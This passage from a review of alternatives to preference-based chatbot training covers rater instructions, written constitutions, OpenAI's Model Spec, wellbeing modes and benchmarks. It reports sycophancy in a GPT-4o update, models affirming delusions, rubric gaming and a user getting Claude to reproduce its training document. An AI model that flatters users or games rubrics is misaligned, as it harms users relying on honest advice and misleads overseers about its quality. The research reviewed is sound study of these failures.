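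Some evidence supports the choice of markers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic answers that made people less willing to apologize also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. But psychologists have mostly studied perspective-taking as a personal habit, and being prompted by a chatbot to take someone else's perspective may not have the same benefit. Anderson and colleagues say researchers still need to check the markers against outcomes that matter.

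A model could also learn to exploit rubrics during training. It might end every answer by asking how the other person sees things, even when that person is violent and the user needs help to leave. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics emphasizing values such as empathy made a small model agree inappropriately more often, so a caring rubric is not safe by default.

### Teaching raters to judge differently

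Another possibility is to keep human raters but change what they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle collects coins and tries to reach a goal. Participants compared pairs of short drives. One way to compare them is by partial return, the points each vehicle collected during the drive. Another is by regret, or how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

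regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the best total the vehicle can expect from position s, and Q*(s, a) is the best it can still expect after taking action a there. In a lottery, winning has a better partial return than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. Raters who judge advice by its outcome face the same problem, because reckless advice sometimes turns out well.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to steer people towards judging paths by either partial return or regret. The first showed participants each path's partial return or regret, and the second taught them to calculate it. Both shifted choices significantly towards the intended standard. The third changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected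 better decision-making moved them only slightly towards regret, and the shift was not significant.

The teaching was less successful when participants learned a standard in one game and then judged another, as only partial return carried over. People taught to use regret said they found it harder to concentrate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. But untrained participants already judged more by regret than by partial return, so there was less to gain from teaching regret. The teaching and question experiments had only nine or ten people in each group.

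For chatbots, the equivalent would be to ask raters which answer gives better advice to a person in this position, instead of which one they prefer. Hall and Hart's experiment suggests that wording can matter there too, because people liked the validating chatbot more but felt they learned more from the challenging one. This would be easy to try, but raters of relationship advice don't know exactly what each outcome is worth, as the game's players did for each coin and obstacle. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were also trying to make choices fit the training algorithm's assumptions, not to make them wiser.

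In some research, annotators changed their judgments when they believed they were teaching an AI system, sometimes overriding their own opinion to instill a norm. Telling raters how their answers will be used may therefore push them to judge responses by the standard of a good assistant. It may also lead them to reward advice that sounds responsible, whether or not it would help.

### Training on written principles

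Developers can also write down how a good assistant behaves and train the model to follow that description. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model revises answers according to written principles and supplies the comparisons that train the reward model. The principles can mention the user's long-term interests even though nobody measures those interests.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe what Anthropic wants from its general-access models. They write that the document plays "a crucial role" in training. They ask Claude to consider users' immediate desires, ultimate goals, right to make their own decisions, and wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing. For example, if a user says their boss will fire them unless some code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

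Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so giving them the code is fine unless they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

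Anthropic also tries to avoid imposing its own idea of a good life. It suggests that Claude serve people's long-term wellbeing by drawing on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. For example, people generally see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, and moralizing as disrespectful. This is close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to align AI with the standards of its role, except that Anthropic wrote the standards.

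Askell and colleagues mostly prefer explained values to strict rules because narrow training can have broad effects. A model taught always to recommend professional help, even when it isn't in the person's interest, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. However, compliance with values is harder to check than compliance with rules. Judging whether a stranger would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the model is harder than verifying that an answer recommended a therapist.

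OpenAI publishes a formal framework for model behavior, the Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should be like a "firm sounding board" and not a sponge that hands out praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to optimize for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

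Models do not always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025), which compares models with their developers' published rules, cites the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which produced sycophancy that OpenAI's rules already prohibited. OpenAI had begun collecting difficult prompts in February to test how well its models followed each principle, but its release process in April still had no test for sycophancy.

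Methods such as Constitutional AI also generally judge outputs in isolation, as Denton and colleagues point out, and better enforcement of the principles wouldn't fix this. A judge can rate a reassuring answer kind and honest with no information that the user has already received twenty-nine like it. Applying the constitution's test for reliance would require the user's history, and even then the judge would be predicting what is good for the user rather than observing it.

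### A separate mode for wellbeing

None of these signals has to replace the immediate rating everywhere. Anderson and colleagues, for example, propose an optional wellbeing mode that would let the user choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. The provider would train the mode on several goals, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and support for the user's agency, and set explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. The weight of each goal would depend on the context and the chosen role.

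In this mode, the assistant would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. It could then slow down, describe the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role. This would address a weakness of fixed roles, since a person who began with a collaborator may need something else by the end of the night.

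Anderson and colleagues say preference tuning can stay the default, as some critics want, because the wellbeing mode is an addition. They answer the charge of paternalism by giving users a choice and the right to overrule the assistant. Others object that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to measure. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but note that the signals companies use now also have long-term effects on people's lives, which nobody audits. They would first use voluntary follow-up surveys only to evaluate the model, then train on the answers once researchers had validated them.

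The fourth objection is that product design is enough, so training doesn't need to change. Companies could add roles, reminders and instructions to the models they already have. Anderson and colleagues reply that training for approval will keep undermining such additions. That is plausible, but they don't test it, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In the Georgia Tech simulations described by Lee, a plain instruction made models affirm delusions much less often. Companies can also change instructions quickly when they turn out badly. It is unknown whether the effect of instructions would last through weeks of conversation with a real user.

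Denton and colleagues focus more on the goals of training in general than on a separate mode. They propose keeping immediate usefulness as a goal, adding long-term goals, and asking developers to find out where the two conflict. They warn against repeating what happened with recommender systems, where companies that set out to optimize "long-term value" mostly measured it by retention.

Denton and colleagues also describe effects that most of the proposed signals would not detect. In one year-long study they cite, cancer specialists using AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. A doctor asked after two days, or even two months, might have reported only the gain. Other studies they cite suggest that AI helps people produce ideas but makes different people's ideas more alike. No signal about individual users would reveal this loss of variety, because each user can still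 be better off. Denton and colleagues offer no training method, and say that the field first needs ways to turn long-term studies into objectives that developers can use at scale.

### Benchmarks, and whether they predict outcomes in people

Before training on any of these signals, a developer might test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of conversations with a scoring rule. Anderson and colleagues call for benchmarks that test whether a model can offer sympathy without endorsing a doubtful claim. They also want simulated conversations over many turns, to see whether a model entrenches a user's belief or deepens the user's reliance on it. Developers would repeat the tests after every major update and check whether the model agrees more with some groups of users than with others.

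Such a benchmark measures what a model writes, and its connection to wellbeing is an assumption until someone tests it. The obvious test is to give people models with different scores and see whether those with higher-scoring models fare better. Anderson and colleagues describe what benchmarks should cover but don't present one that has passed this test.

Kirk and colleagues' measure of relationship-seeking behavior ties a quick test of a model to evidence about its users. They varied a model's warmth in a four-week trial and placed 100 released models on the same scale. A developer can therefore look up a model's position and see roughly how a similar setting affected people. However, the measure covers only one trait, and the trial used a single older model.

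Without such a link, a good score can be falsely reassuring. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, standard tests did not detect the harm to a few gameable users, and a wellbeing benchmark whose scenarios include only typical users would probably miss it too.

### What developers are known to use

Written principles are the only signal here that a leading developer openly trains on. Anthropic says in its constitution that it does this, and it was doing so before it published the document. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier version in late 2025, after which Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it had been used in training the model. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec. Instructing raters is also standard practice and goes back at least to InstructGPT, but the rater training that Hatgis-Kessell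 and colleagues tested differs from ordinary guidelines.

No developer is publicly known to train a general chatbot on simulated hindsight, delayed ratings or predictions of users' later wellbeing. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, companies trained shopping assistants on satisfaction at the end of the conversation rather than on whether the purchase worked out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believed in 2026 that comparisons of multi-turn conversations were not yet common in training. Denton and colleagues, who work at one of the largest developers, write that evidence about long-term effects rarely reaches the people who set training objectives.

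Companies reveal little about their reward signals, so some may be using these alternatives privately. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight but did not say how it would measure it. Anderson and colleagues would require any provider that markets a wellbeing mode to state whether it optimizes the mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or later outcomes. Outsiders could then check the mode's behavior against the stated goal.
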